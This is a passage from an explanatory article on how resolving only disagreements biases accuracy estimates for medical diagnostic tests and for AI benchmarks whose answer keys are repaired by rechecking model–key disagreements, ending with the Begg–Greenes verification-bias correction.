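| After resolving disagreements | 97.8% (45/46) | 100% (174/174) |

The original sensitivity estimate was 4.6 points too high, and resolution increases the error to 11.5 points. The specificity estimate moves closer to the truth, although the test now appears to give no false positives.

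The error comes entirely from seven people whom nobody retests. Six are ill and negative on both tests, and one is healthy and positive on both. With a perfect resolver, the revised figures are

sensitivity = (true positives + shared false positives) / (ill people − shared misses + shared false positives)

specificity = (true negatives + shared misses) / (healthy people − shared false positives + shared misses)

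For sensitivity, this is (44 + 1)/(51 − 6 + 1), or 45/46. The six ill people missed by both the new test and the reference are left out of the count of ill people, which removes six of the new test's seven misses from the calculation. The one false positive they share is counted as a correct positive. Neither kind of shared error can lower the revised figures, so with a perfect resolver they are never below the true ones.

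The two tests in this example share far more errors than they would by chance. The new test misses 7 of the 51 ill people and the comparator misses 11, so if their errors were independent, they would both miss only about 1.5. The revised sensitivity would then be about 89%, less than 3 points too high. The size of the bias therefore depends on whether the tests' errors are conditionally independent, even when the resolver is perfect.

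The FDA also gives a version with the same ill people but four times as many healthy ones, in which both tests perform as before. Because the condition is rarer, the new test's positive agreement with the comparator drops from 90.9% to 76.8%. After resolution, the estimated sensitivity would be 48/49, or 98.0%. The true sensitivity is still 86.3%, so resolution turns an estimate about 10 points too low into one about 12 points too high.

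### What the unchecked agreements can hide

In the study by Wu and colleagues, the laboratory had also run PCR on the 294 specimens that were negative on both the EIA and culture, and two were positive. Alonzo and Pepe recalculated the EIA's accuracy, counting everyone who was positive on culture or PCR as infected. Its sensitivity fell from the original 87.0% to 82.8% (24/29), whereas resolving only the disagreements had raised it to 92.3%. Neither culture nor PCR is perfect, so 82.8% isn't necessarily the true sensitivity, but it takes account of infections that only PCR found.

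Even a few such infections would change the result. If 9 of the 294 specimens (about 3%) had been positive on PCR, the sensitivity by this method would have been 66.7%. The study included few infected people, so each additional miss lowers the sensitivity a lot.

These specimens affect specificity much less. Alonzo and Pepe found that it would fall only from 99% to 98% if half of the 294 were positive. Most people in the study are healthy, so moving some of them to the infected group hardly changes the share of the rest who test positive.

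Not rechecking double negatives, the cases that are negative on both the new test and the reference standard, saves the most work in studies of rare conditions. But in those studies, even a small error rate among the double negatives can make the true sensitivity much lower than the estimate. Audits of AI benchmarks have the same problem when they recheck only the questions where models' answers differ from the answer key.

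### A coin flip as the resolver

The FDA points out that settling disagreements by coin flip would improve the apparent agreement between two tests, even though a coin gives no information about who is ill. In its example, the tests disagree nine times, and a coin would settle about half of these in the new test's favour. On average, overall agreement would rise from 95.9% to 98.0%, apparent sensitivity from 90.9% to about 95.5%, and apparent specificity from 97.2% to about 98.6%.

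The effect is larger if the index test is also a coin flip. In the earlier example of 1,000 people, 108 were positive on the reference and 892 were negative. A coin-flip index test would be positive for 54 of the 108 and 446 of the 892, so its apparent sensitivity and specificity would both be 50%. If a second coin then resolves the 500 disagreements, it confirms 223 of the 446 apparent false positives, which now count as infections that the index test found. It also clears 27 of the 54 people whom the index test seemed to have missed. The index test now has 277 hits and 27 misses, so its apparent sensitivity rises to 91%, and its apparent specificity rises to 68%.

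The index test is a coin flip with a true Youden's J of zero, yet rechecking its disagreements with a second coin gives it an apparent J of 0.59. If the second coin had replaced the reference for all 1,000 people, the index test would have agreed with it about half the time. The apparent J is higher because the second coin was flipped only where the index test and the reference disagreed, so a flip could turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse.

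### When the new test helps to define the truth

In discrepant analysis, the reference used for each person depends partly on the index test's result. In the study by Wu and colleagues, six culture-negative specimens were positive on PCR. The EIA, the test under evaluation, was positive for four of these, so discrepant analysis reclassified those four patients as infected. It was negative for the other two, so they stayed classified as uninfected. All six patients had the same culture and PCR results and were classified differently only because their EIA results differed.

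Epidemiologists call this incorporation bias, since the index test's result becomes part of the standard for judging it. In a guide for emergency physicians, Kohn, Carpenter and Newman list it among the five main kinds of bias in studies of test accuracy. They also list differential verification bias, which arises when different patients receive different reference tests. Discrepant analysis has both problems, because the original reference is the standard for cases where the tests agree and the resolver is the standard for the rest.

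The revised sensitivity is biased, and it is also hard to interpret because the list of infected people used to calculate it depends on the test being evaluated. Two companies could evaluate different tests on the same specimens, with the same culture results and the same resolver, and get different lists. Comparing the two sensitivities would then be misleading, even if neither company had made a mistake.

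The problem extends beyond retesting disagreements. The FDA recommends against comparing a new test with any combination of other tests if the new test's result affects which of them are run or how they are combined. A laboratory can still run additional tests in stages, as long as it chooses who gets them without using the new test's result.

### When the resolver makes the same mistakes

A perfect resolver removes the index test's advantage only in the disagreements, not in the agreements. In practice, the resolver is often another imperfect test, and it may work much like the index test. If it repeats the index test's false positives, it will reclassify healthy people as infected, so the index test's mistakes will count as successes.

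In the extreme case, the resolver always agrees with the new test. It would then settle all nine disagreements among the FDA's 220 people in the new test's favour, and estimated sensitivity and specificity would both be 100%. Running the new test again on the same specimens could have nearly the same effect. The FDA says that repeating either of the original tests provides no useful information about accuracy.

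Shared errors can also come from the specimen, even when the resolver targets a different part of the bacterium's DNA. *A retrospective evaluation of the Euroarray STI-11 multiplex system* describes a test for eight sexually transmitted infections that disagreed with earlier results on 53 of 313 specimens. The researchers settled 52 of these with a third PCR, which agreed with the new test in 34 cases. They called the third test independent, but it used the same DNA preparation, so if DNA was lost or contaminated during preparation, both tests could be wrong.

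*Agreement between gastrointestinal panel testing and standard microbiology methods for detecting pathogens*, a review of tests for gut infections, found a similar weakness in the four of its ten studies that rechecked disagreements. Their confirmatory tests were not sufficiently independent of the tests being compared.

### The dispute over specificity

Laboratories had been using discrepant analysis for at least 12 years before Hadgu (1996) criticised it in *The discrepancy in discrepant analysis*. Hadgu argued that the method biases estimates of sensitivity and specificity upwards, even when the test used to resolve disagreements is perfect. In 1998, William Miller reached the same conclusion using algebra and numerical examples.

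Lipman and Astles (1998), in *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis*, found that the bias is usually but not always upwards. Its size and direction depend on the sensitivity and specificity of all three tests. The share of people who are ill also matters, especially for the bias in estimates of sensitivity and positive predictive value (the share of positive results that are correct).

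Low prevalence can make the bias worse. Suppose a test finds 80% of ill people, the reference finds everyone the test misses, and both give false positives for the same 1% of healthy people. If 500 of 1,000 people are ill, the test finds 400 of them, and there are 5 shared false positives. With a perfect resolver, the revised sensitivity is 405/505, or 80.2%. If only 10 of the 1,000 are ill, the test finds 8 of them, but there are 9.9 shared false positives, and the revised sensitivity is 17.9/19.9, or 90%. If the test has no other false positives, its revised positive predictive value is 100% in both populations, but the true value in the second is only 45%.

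Green, Black and Johnson (1998), in *Evaluation of bias in diagnostic-test sensitivity and specificity estimates*, compared the bias from discrepant analysis with the bias from using culture alone, under conditions typical of studies of DNA amplification tests for chlamydia. They concluded that discrepant analysis produces a small bias in specificity, generally less than culture alone does. They were less positive about sensitivity, because there are several competing biases and the result depends critically on whether culture's specificity is exactly 100% or slightly lower.

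We can reproduce this pattern with an example. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 people are infected and that culture finds 70 of them. An amplification test has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, and its errors are independent of culture's. A perfect resolver retests only the specimens that are positive on the amplification test and negative on culture, which is the version of discrepant analysis that Green and colleagues describe. These are the results for two values of culture's specificity:

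| Culture's specificity | Method | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either | True values | 90.0% | 99.0% |
| 100% | Culture alone | 90.0% | 96.1% |
| 100% | Discrepant analysis | 92.8% | 99.0% |
| 99% | Culture alone | 79.9% | 96.1% |
| 99% | Discrepant analysis | 85.0% | 99.0% |

Culture misses 30 infections, and the amplification test finds 27 of them. If culture alone is the reference, these 27 look like false positives and reduce the apparent specificity by nearly 3 percentage points. Discrepant analysis reclassifies all 27 as true positives. The three infections that both tests miss still count as correct negatives, but they have almost no effect on the estimated specificity because there are about 900 healthy people.

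The same three infections have a larger effect on sensitivity. When culture has perfect specificity, using culture alone gives the correct sensitivity of 90%. Discrepant analysis does not count the three infections that both tests missed, so it wrongly raises the estimate to 90/97, or 92.8%.

When culture's specificity is 99%, it gives false positives for nine healthy people. The amplification test is correctly negative for almost all of them, but these results count as misses, and this version of the method doesn't retest them. Counting them as misses lowers the revised sensitivity, while the infections that both tests miss raise it. In this example, the two biases cancel if culture's specificity is about 99.7%. Few laboratories could know culture's specificity precisely enough to tell which bias was larger.

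Retesting the specimens that are positive only on culture would remove the downward bias. The revised sensitivity would then be 92.8% whether culture's specificity was 99% or 100%.

Hadgu replied in *Discrepant analysis* that the favourable conclusions about specificity were incorrect. Using an example from published research, Hadgu showed that the method can overestimate both sensitivity and specificity by clinically important amounts. Hadgu also called the method unscientific in principle, because a new test should play no part in deciding who has the disease.

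The example above makes the method look good for specificity partly because it assumes a perfect resolver. The amplification test gives nine false positives when culture's specificity is 100%. If the resolver were a similar test that made the same nine errors, the revised specificity would be 100%. This error of one percentage point could mislead a clinic that screened 1,000 people of whom 10 were infected. The test would find 9 infections and give about 10 false positives, so more than half of its positive results would be wrong. A clinic that believed the specificity was 100% would treat every positive result as an infection.

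Green and colleagues' conclusion about specificity is therefore reasonable for a reference that misses many cases but almost never gives a false positive, as long as the resolver does not repeat the new test's false positives. They also compared discrepant analysis with culture alone, which can itself be badly biased. Hadgu, Miller, and Lipman and Astles mainly compared discrepant analysis with the truth. It can be better than an uncorrected comparison and still overestimate accuracy.

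Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016), in *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies*, compared several methods algebraically and were surprised to find that discrepant analysis was preferable in some scenarios. The earlier example of 1,000 people is a case where it works well. The index test's true sensitivity and specificity there are both 95%. With a perfect resolver for all disagreements, the results depend on how the two tests' errors are related:

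| Relation between errors | Before resolution | After resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 80.0% and 94.0% | 95.5% and 95.1% |
| Overlapping as much as possible | 100% and 96.4% | 100% and 97.0% |

The first figure in each pair is sensitivity and the second is specificity. If the errors are independent, the tests are both wrong on only one or two people, and discrepant analysis almost recovers the true values. If the errors overlap as much as possible, the tests are both wrong on 23 people, and discrepant analysis leaves sensitivity 5 points too high and moves specificity further from its true value.

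A researcher can't tell a favourable case from an unfavourable one by looking at the resolved disagreements, because the number of shared errors is hidden among the agreements. Even tests that work by different mechanisms may both miss mild infections. Subtil and colleagues note that errors can also be negatively related if two tests tend to detect different groups of patients. The tests would then share fewer misses, and discrepant analysis would be less biased than if their errors were independent.

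### What resolving disagreements can still show

In February 1998, while the dispute was still going on, the FDA held a joint meeting of four advisory panels on how to handle discrepant results. It published draft guidance in 2003 and the final version in 2007. The guidance calls discrepant resolution "just a more complicated wrong solution" to the problem of an imperfect comparator.

In guidance that is not legally binding, the FDA recommends that companies not present a revised table or use one to calculate sensitivity, specificity or agreement. It recommends that they instead report the original table, describe the comparator, and give the positive and negative percent agreement with confidence intervals. These are the same fractions as apparent sensitivity and specificity, but their names do not imply that the comparator is always right.

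Companies may still retest disagreements if they report the resolver's results separately and mark the status of people who weren't retested as unavailable. The FDA says that for an unbiased estimate of accuracy, the resolver must be a reference standard and must also test at least some of the people on whom the original tests agreed. The calculation must then account for how the researchers chose those people.

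If the resolver is a reference standard, retesting the disagreements can show which of the two tests is right more often. In the FDA's example, the new test was right about eight of the nine people and the comparator about one. When the two tests agree, they are both right or both wrong, so the agreements can't change which test has more correct results.

Both tests are also wrong about seven other people, so the comparator makes 15 errors and the new test makes 8, a much smaller ratio than the eight-to-one result among the disagreements. If the resolver is perfect, the difference of seven errors among these 220 people is certain, but the ratio can't be found by resolving only the disagreements because it depends on the number of shared errors. The difference may change in a population with a different prevalence.

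For some purposes, researchers may not need to recheck every kind of agreement. Alonzo and Pepe note that discrepant analysis gives the same positive predictive value as counting as infected anyone who is positive on either culture or the resolver. That calculation doesn't use specimens that are negative on the index test. Alonzo and Pepe suggest that the method could be acceptable for a study concerned only with positive predictive value or specificity, as long as the researchers interpret the results carefully. This assumes that culture and the resolver have few false positives, whereas the FDA's objection to revised tables applies to any comparator.

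### Continued use

Alonzo and Pepe reported in 1998 that some researchers knew about the bias but thought accepting it was better than using culture alone. The method remained in use after the FDA issued its guidance. *Clinical Performance of the Xpert® CT/NG Test for Detection of Chlamydia trachomatis* reports an evaluation in Chinese hospitals that compared Xpert with a Roche test and resolved disagreements by DNA sequencing. For chlamydia in urine, sequencing agreed with Xpert on only 3 of 11 disagreements. The study nevertheless reports a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 98.3% "after discrepant resolution". An infection that both tests missed could not have lowered that sensitivity, because nobody would have sequenced the specimen.

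*Development and Evaluation of a Point-of-Care Test in a Low-Resource Setting* describes a similar procedure for a chlamydia test in Fiji. The researchers did no further testing when the new test agreed with Xpert. When the two differed, they ran another PCR without revealing the original results and accepted whichever result two of the three tests gave. Concealing the original results prevents them from influencing whoever reads the third test. But the first two tests already disagree, so the third always decides the outcome and the two-of-three rule doesn't provide an independent majority.

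*Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* shows how researchers can investigate disagreements without revising the results. The study used additional PCR tests to examine apparent false positives and false negatives in patients' joint fluid when enough of the specimen remained. It reported the findings but calculated the panel's performance from the original, unresolved results.

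## What happens when AI benchmarks are repaired by rechecking disagreements?

AI researchers who suspect errors in an answer key rarely have time to recheck every question, so they often recheck only those where models disagreed with the key. They then correct the key where it was wrong and score the models again. This is discrepant analysis applied to a benchmark. The repaired key has fewer errors than the original, but the models share most of the errors that remain. The new scores therefore favour the models whose answers determined which questions to recheck.

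### An invented benchmark of 1,000 questions

The numbers in this example are invented. A benchmark has 1,000 multiple-choice questions, and its key is wrong on 60 of them. Model A answers as follows:

| | True answer | Same wrong answer as the key | Another wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 940 questions with a correct key | 850 | – | 90 |
| 60 questions with a wrong key | 35 | 15 | 10 |

Model A gives the true answer to 885 questions, so its true accuracy is 88.5%. It matches the key on 865 questions, so its raw score is 86.5%.

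Suppose an expert who never makes mistakes rechecks the 135 questions where model A and the key differ. The key is right on 90 of them, so the expert leaves those answers unchanged. The expert corrects the key on the other 45, and model A gets credit for the 35 where it had given the true answer. Its score rises to 900 out of 1,000, or 90.0%.

The expert has found 45 of the 60 errors. On the other 15 questions, model A gave the same wrong answer as the key, so nobody rechecked them and model A still gets credit for them. In general,

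raw score = true accuracy + shared errors − true answers marked wrong

repaired score = true accuracy + shared errors

where each term is a share of all questions. The raw score contains two errors that pull in opposite directions, and the recheck removes only the one that was lowering the score. With a perfect expert, the repaired score can't be lower than either the raw score or the true accuracy.

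Repair brings a model's score closer to the truth only if the model had more than twice as many correct answers marked wrong as shared errors. Model A had 35 correct answers marked wrong and 15 shared errors, so repair moves its score from 2.0 points too low to 1.5 points too high. If it had had 25 of each, its raw score of 87.5% would have been right, and repair would have raised it to 90.0%.

A second model, B, gives each kind of answer as often as model A but makes its errors independently. On average, it gives the true answer to about 26 of the 45 corrected questions and repeats the key's error on about 4 of the 15 uncorrected ones. Its score on the repaired key is about 88.0%.

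The two models are equally accurate and had the same raw score, but model A is now two points ahead because the expert rechecked its disagreements. If the expert had rechecked model B's disagreements instead, model B would be two points ahead.

An evaluator can reduce this advantage by using both models to choose questions. The table shows the average results for several rules, with a third model, C, that is as accurate as the other two and also makes its errors independently:

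| Questions rechecked | Number rechecked | Key errors found | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A disagrees with the key | 135 | 45 | 90.0% | 88.0% | 88.0% |
| A and B both disagree | 42 | 34 | 89.1% | 89.1% | 87.6% |
| A or B disagrees | 228 | 56 | 88.9% | 88.9% | 88.4% |
| All | 1,000 | 60 | 88.5% | 88.5% | 88.5% |

Rechecking a question only when both models disagree with its key is efficient, since about 80% of the rechecked keys are wrong. But it leaves 26 wrong keys, and models A and B still score 1.5 points higher than model C. Rechecking when either model disagrees reduces the gap to half a point but requires more than five times as many checks. If models A and B tended to make the same mistakes, the second model would add less, and more wrong keys would remain.

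### The error rate among rechecked questions

In the example, a third of the keys that the expert rechecked for model A were wrong, compared with 6% of all keys. Reports of real audits often lead with the error rate among rechecked keys, which is easy to mistake for the rate among all keys.

Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with 48,662 questions. They ran ten models and flagged a question when at least half of the models with a readable answer chose the same answer and it differed from the key. This flagged 1,140 questions. GPT-5.4 then checked 998 of them by searching authoritative sources, such as official databases of software vulnerabilities:

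| Result of the check | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Key wrong, models' answer right | 238 | 23.8% |
| Key right | 653 | 65.4% |
| Both wrong | 16 | 1.6% |
| Uncertain | 91 | 9.1% |

One confirmed error concerns the length of an internet data packet with a 20-byte header and a 32-byte payload. The answer key listed 60 bytes, but most models correctly answered 52.

Berriche and colleagues warn that 23.8% is the precision of their flags, not the benchmarks' error rate. The 254 wrong keys they found are about 0.5% of all the questions, but that isn't the error rate either, because they did not check the 47,522 unflagged questions. If 1% of those had wrong keys, the audit would have missed about 475 errors, nearly twice as many as it found. Their rule could not flag a wrong key when most of the models gave the same wrong answer.

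On each of the 653 questions where the key was right, at least half of the models agreed on the same wrong answer. Agreement among models is therefore weak evidence against a key, and changing the key to the majority answer without checking would have added more errors than it removed.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit that used a single model's failures to choose which programming tasks to check. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problems from open-source Python projects and grades a model's solution by running tests on the code, so the tests act as the reference standard. The audit covered the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138. Some tests required a particular function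 name that the problem description didn't mention, and others checked for features it didn't specify.

That is about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. The other 362 tasks were outside the audit, so the true share could be higher. OpenAI was more likely to audit tasks that models failed, so the audit was likely to include tasks whose tests reject correct solutions and miss those whose tests accept incorrect ones, since these let models pass.

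Rechecking disagreements could also miss a flawed task if o3 had seen its solution during training, because o3 could then pass the flawed test and leave no disagreement to recheck. GPT-5.2, a later model, solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and in at least one case its written reasoning used knowledge of the software's later release notes.

### Errors among the questions nobody flagged

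Few audits check a sample of the unflagged items, but an influential early one did. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for errors in ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. They used confident learning, an algorithm that flags an item when a trained model's predicted probabilities suggest a different label. Five crowd workers then reviewed each flagged item, except in the two largest datasets, where they reviewed a sample of the flagged items. The original label counted as an error if fewer than three of the five workers chose it.

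On average, 51% of the flagged labels were real errors, which gave an estimated error rate of at least 3.3% across the ten datasets. For ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories, the figure was about 6%. The true rates could be higher because this method counts every unflagged label as correct.

Northcutt and colleagues then had experts review 934 flagged ImageNet photographs and 1,000 unflagged ones, chosen at random from each category. The experts found errors in 41.4% of the flagged photographs and 16.0% of the unflagged ones. Unflagged photographs made up 89% of the dataset, so their errors amounted to about 14% of all ImageNet labels. Adding these raised the estimated error rate from 6% to about 20%, which means that most of the errors were in photographs the algorithm had not flagged.

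Many of these were not simple mistakes, however. In 9.1% of the unflagged photographs, the original label and an alternative both applied, for example because the photograph showed two objects. In another 3.7%, neither label applied, and only 3.2% clearly should have had the alternative label. The number of wrong labels in ImageNet therefore depends partly on whether a photograph of two objects can have one correct label.

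A random sample also gives a poor estimate if the reviewers miss errors. Epoch AI, the research group that runs the FrontierMath benchmark of difficult mathematics problems, once had experts review a random sample of the problems a second time, and they found errors in about 1 in 20. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported on its web page *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that most of the flags were probably valid.

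*FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12 after a human review. The benchmark has only several hundred problems, so the earlier reviewers probably missed many errors, even though choosing problems at random had avoided selection bias. The notice does not explain how the AI-assisted review flagged problems, so it is unclear whether the revision favours any particular model.

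### Models that help to choose the questions

One way to avoid favouring the models under evaluation is to use other models to choose which questions to recheck. Hao, Lu and colleagues (2026) did this for ImageNet in *When Models Know When They Do Not Know Calibration, Cascading, and Cleaning*. They flagged a photograph when the models ranked third and fourth on a public leaderboard both disagreed with its label. Also requiring both models to be highly confident produced fewer flags, but a larger share of them were correct.

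Human annotators checked 1,000 of the flagged photographs. They found labelling problems in about two thirds of those flagged only by this method, compared with 54% of those flagged only by confident learning. Hao and colleagues then tested a system that combined the models ranked first and second. Its accuracy was 90.1% on the original labels and 96.3% after cleaning, and they concluded that ImageNet was nearly saturated, meaning that models had almost no room left to improve on it.

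If separate models select the questions to recheck, the scored model no longer influences the selection, but it keeps its advantage unless its errors differ from theirs. In the invented example, a new model that made exactly the same mistakes as model A would also score 90.0% on the repaired key. Leading image classifiers may well share errors, since developers train many of them on the same data. Any wrong label that both the cleaning models and the scored system reproduced would still count as a correct answer in the 96.3%. Given how many errors experts found in unflagged ImageNet photographs in 2021, this figure is weak evidence about how much room for improvement remains.

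For MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, Hao and colleagues found human checking too expensive, so they used GPT-4o to judge the answer keys that two other language models had flagged. As with the chlamydia tests, GPT-4o may repeat the errors of those models, so its judgments can't establish how many of the flagged keys were wrong.

The advantage may also explain part of a 2021 result from Northcutt and colleagues, who compared 34 models on only those ImageNet photographs where crowd workers had preferred the algorithm's label to the original. When the corrected labels replaced the originals, the large model NASNet fell from first to 29th and the small model ResNet-18 rose from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggested that larger models are better at learning the systematic errors in a dataset's labels, or that researchers had tuned newer models to fit the original test labels.

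But the algorithm's labels for ImageNet came from ResNet-50, another model in the same family. The comparison included only photographs for which ResNet-50 disagreed with the original label and workers agreed with its alternative. ResNet-50 itself rose from 20th to second. Similar models were likely to do well on these photographs even if model size made no difference. The explanations that Northcutt and colleagues gave may still be right, but this comparison can't separate them from the effect of using ResNet-50 to choose the photographs. On the full test set, correcting the labels left the models' ranking largely unchanged.

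A model can gain a further advantage if it also acts as the resolver. In the cybersecurity audit, GPT-5.4 was one of the ten models whose answers raised the flags, and it then decided which flags were valid. Two people reviewed 50 of its decisions. They confirmed 46, found two mistaken, and found the evidence inconclusive for the other two. Even a small error rate matters when most flagged keys are correct. If the expert in the invented example wrongly sided with model A on 5% of the 90 questions where the key was right, model A would gain almost another half point.

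Berriche and colleagues avoided both problems when comparing ten models by scoring them against the original answer keys. Anyone who applied their 238 corrections and ranked the same models again would have to consider how GPT-5.4 had influenced the new key.

Evaluators can look for this advantage by scoring a model that did not help choose the questions. In the example, the repair raises model A's score by 3.5 points and model B's by 1.5. In the word-sense benchmark described earlier, GPT-5.5, which had helped choose items, gained half a point more from the last revision than Claude Fable 5, which had not. That difference could come from this advantage, a real difference in accuracy, or chance. The comparison would also miss any advantage the two models shared because they made the same errors.

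### Scoring only the disputed questions

The bias can reverse if an evaluator keeps only the rechecked questions. Model A gave the true answer to 35 of the 135 questions where it disagreed with the key, so it would score 26% on a benchmark made from them. Model B, which is equally accurate overall, would score about 80%. The gap arises because those questions include every mistake model A made except the 15 it shared with the key, but only a few of model B's mistakes.

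The language-learning company Duolingo made a dataset partly by rechecking disagreements. Gao, Monroe and colleagues (*WhoSaidIt*, 2026) began with about 195,000 short texts that human annotators had labelled for what they revealed about the speaker, such as whether the speaker was a child or a vegetarian. They refined the labelling guidelines, had a language model apply them to part of the collection, and compared its labels with the original ones. Then they sampled about two disagreements for every agreement and had annotators label these texts again.

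This design has two strengths. The sample includes cases where the model agreed with the original labels, so annotators could find errors the two shared. The annotators also made their first judgements without seeing the model's answers, although a senior expert later reviewed some cases where their judgements differed from the model's. Gao and colleagues still warn that using a model in this process may shift the dataset towards the model's way of drawing distinctions. They describe the result as a challenging benchmark, not an unbiased sample of Duolingo's data.

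Four models tested on the new labels had F1 scores between 38% and 44% for identifying children. F1 combines sensitivity with the share of positive answers that are correct. Adding the texts that nobody had relabelled, with their original labels, raised F1 above 70%.

Neither figure measures how well the models would do on ordinary texts. The first comes from a sample with too many difficult cases. The second comes from a larger set whose unrelabelled texts contained proportionally more agreements, and when a model repeated an error in those texts' original labels, its answer still counted as correct. The two sets also had different shares of positive cases, and a higher share raises F1 even if a model's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Only 7% of the relabelled texts were positive for "child", whereas Gao and colleagues had built the larger set to be roughly balanced.

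### Relabelling every question

Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, avoided these problems by repairing the POPE benchmark without using the models' answers. POPE tests whether models that process images report objects that aren't there, using questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" about 500 photographs. Its answers come from the labels of an older dataset. Two people examined all 500 photographs and either agreed on a new answer to each question or marked the question as ambiguous.

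Neuhaus and Hein found that 9.3% of the "yes" answers in the key were wrong and 13.8% were ambiguous, compared with 1.7% and 4.3% of the "no" answers. They corrected the errors, removed the ambiguous questions, and rescored 17 models.

The original key had inflated the scores of models that answered "yes" too readily. InternVL2.5-26B, which answered "yes" to 54% of the original questions, fell from first to tenth in average F1 score. InternVL2.5-78B, a larger model from the same family that answered "yes" to 44%, rose from 12th to second.

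Their results also show that rechecking only disagreements would have missed many of the original key's errors. In the version of POPE that asks about randomly chosen absent objects, InternVL2.5-26B had 60 false positives when scored against the original key and 111 against the new one. For at least 51 of the 111, the model's answer and the original key must therefore both have been wrongly "yes". The original key contained about 140 wrong "yes" answers, so rechecking only this model's disagreements would have missed more than a third of them, and the model would still have been given credit for those answers.

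### A good filter for finding errors

Checking disagreements is still a good way to find errors. In the invented example, rechecking model A's 135 disagreements finds 45 errors, while rechecking 135 randomly chosen questions would find about 8. An error that an expert confirms is real regardless of why the expert checked the question, and correcting it improves the answer key.

Northcutt and colleagues recommend using their algorithm to decide which labels to check. The ImageNet photographs it flagged were 2.6 times as likely to have a labelling error as unflagged ones, so reviewers with little time will find more errors by starting with the flagged photographs. Berriche and colleagues likewise consider disagreement useful for deciding what to check, but not for deciding whether an answer key is wrong.

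The number of errors the filter finds depends on how much checking the evaluator can do. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, using four datasets in which annotators draw boxes around objects such as cars and pedestrians. They first had people annotate the images again without using a model's output to decide where to look. This produced a list of real errors in the original annotations, mostly missing objects, that they could use to test automatic methods of finding errors.

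The simplest method was to check every object that a detection model reported but the original annotations lacked. It found at least 98% of the errors in all four datasets, but only 0.4% to 2.1% of the checks revealed an error, or about one in every 50 to 250. The method missed few errors because the model reported so many objects, most of them with low confidence. A model that gives a single answer to each exam question doesn't produce a long list of alternatives to check.

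Checking only the reports in which the model was most confident was far more efficient. At the confidence cut-off that best balanced finding errors against avoiding wasted checks, 28% to 57% of checks revealed an error, but the method found only 44% to 62% of all errors. Three other, more complicated methods struck a worse balance in every dataset. These figures are approximate because the new annotations also missed some objects, but they suggest that a quick search will leave roughly half of the errors in place.

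For some questions, disagreements are also the right sample to study. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures on SWE-bench Verified were due to the models or the benchmark, so it reviewed tasks that a strong model often failed. It found that flawed tests accounted for many of the failures. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a different one. Because it did not publish a repaired score, its choice of tasks could not give any model an advantage.

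An evaluator who wants a repaired score also has to deal with errors among the agreements. In the invented example, the remaining 15 errors are among the 865 questions where model A matched the key, or about one in 58. Checking all 865 would take more than six times as much work as checking the disagreements and would find a third as many errors, but those 15 errors cause all of the bias in model A's repaired score.

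## Which cases must be rechecked to get an unbiased answer?

To remove this bias, an evaluator can recheck a random sample of the 865 agreements and use it to estimate how many errors all 865 contain, as long as each checked question also counts for the unchecked questions it represents. Medical researchers developed this method for studies in which only some patients undergo the reference test.

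### Verification bias

Doctors are reluctant to perform a biopsy on people who seem healthy, so when biopsy is the reference test, they may verify nearly everyone with a positive index test but few people with a negative one. A researcher who then analyses only the verified patients gets results distorted by verification bias, even if the biopsy is never wrong.

In the earlier example of 1,000 people, the index test has 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity. Suppose that doctors perform a perfect biopsy on everyone who tests positive and on a random fifth of those who test negative:

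| Index test | People | Biopsied | Ill | Healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 140 | 140 | 95 | 45 |
| Negative | 860 | 172 | 1 | 171 |

Among the people who had a biopsy, the test's sensitivity is 99.0% (95/96) and its specificity is 79.2% (171/216). This sensitivity is too high because four of the five ill people the test missed never had a biopsy. The specificity is too low because most of the correct negative results are left out.

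However, the share of ill people within each row is still right. One in 172 of the biopsied negatives is ill, the same share as 5 of all 860 negatives. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* likewise reports that predictive values are unbiased when only the index test's result determines who gets the reference test. The correction uses these within-row shares.

### The Begg–Greenes correction

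Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published the correction in 1983. It multiplies the share of ill people among the checked cases in each row by the total number of people in that row:

ill people in a row = everyone in the row × (ill people checked / people checked)

sensitivity = ill people in the positive row / ill people in both rows

In the example, the positive row has 140 × 95/140 = 95 ill people and the negative row has 860 × 1/172 = 5. Sensitivity is therefore 95/100. The same calculation for healthy people gives a specificity of 855/900, so both figures return to 95%.

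Weighting each checked person by the inverse of their chance of being checked gives the same result. People in the negative row had a one-in-five chance, so each one who was checked counts as five people. With two tests, the researcher calculates a separate weight for each combination of results. In an example from *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias*, 109 of the 111 patients with one combination had the reference test, so each of those 109 counts as 111/109, or about 1.02 patients.

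The correction assumes that selection depends only on recorded results. Among people with the same results, those who are ill must be no more likely to be checked than those who are healthy. Suppose the doctors chose the 172 negatives partly by symptoms that nobody wrote down, and so found four of the five missed cases. With a weight of five, these four count as 20 ill people. The corrected sensitivity is then 95/115, or 82.6%, and no one could detect the error from the data.

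If the doctors had recorded the symptoms, the researcher could have calculated separate weights for people with and without them. *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* describes a version of this for breast cancer diagnosis that accounts for imaging and clinical findings. More recent methods often still assume that nothing unrecorded influenced selection. *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025) proposes two such methods, which aim to give more precise estimates than an earlier resampling method.

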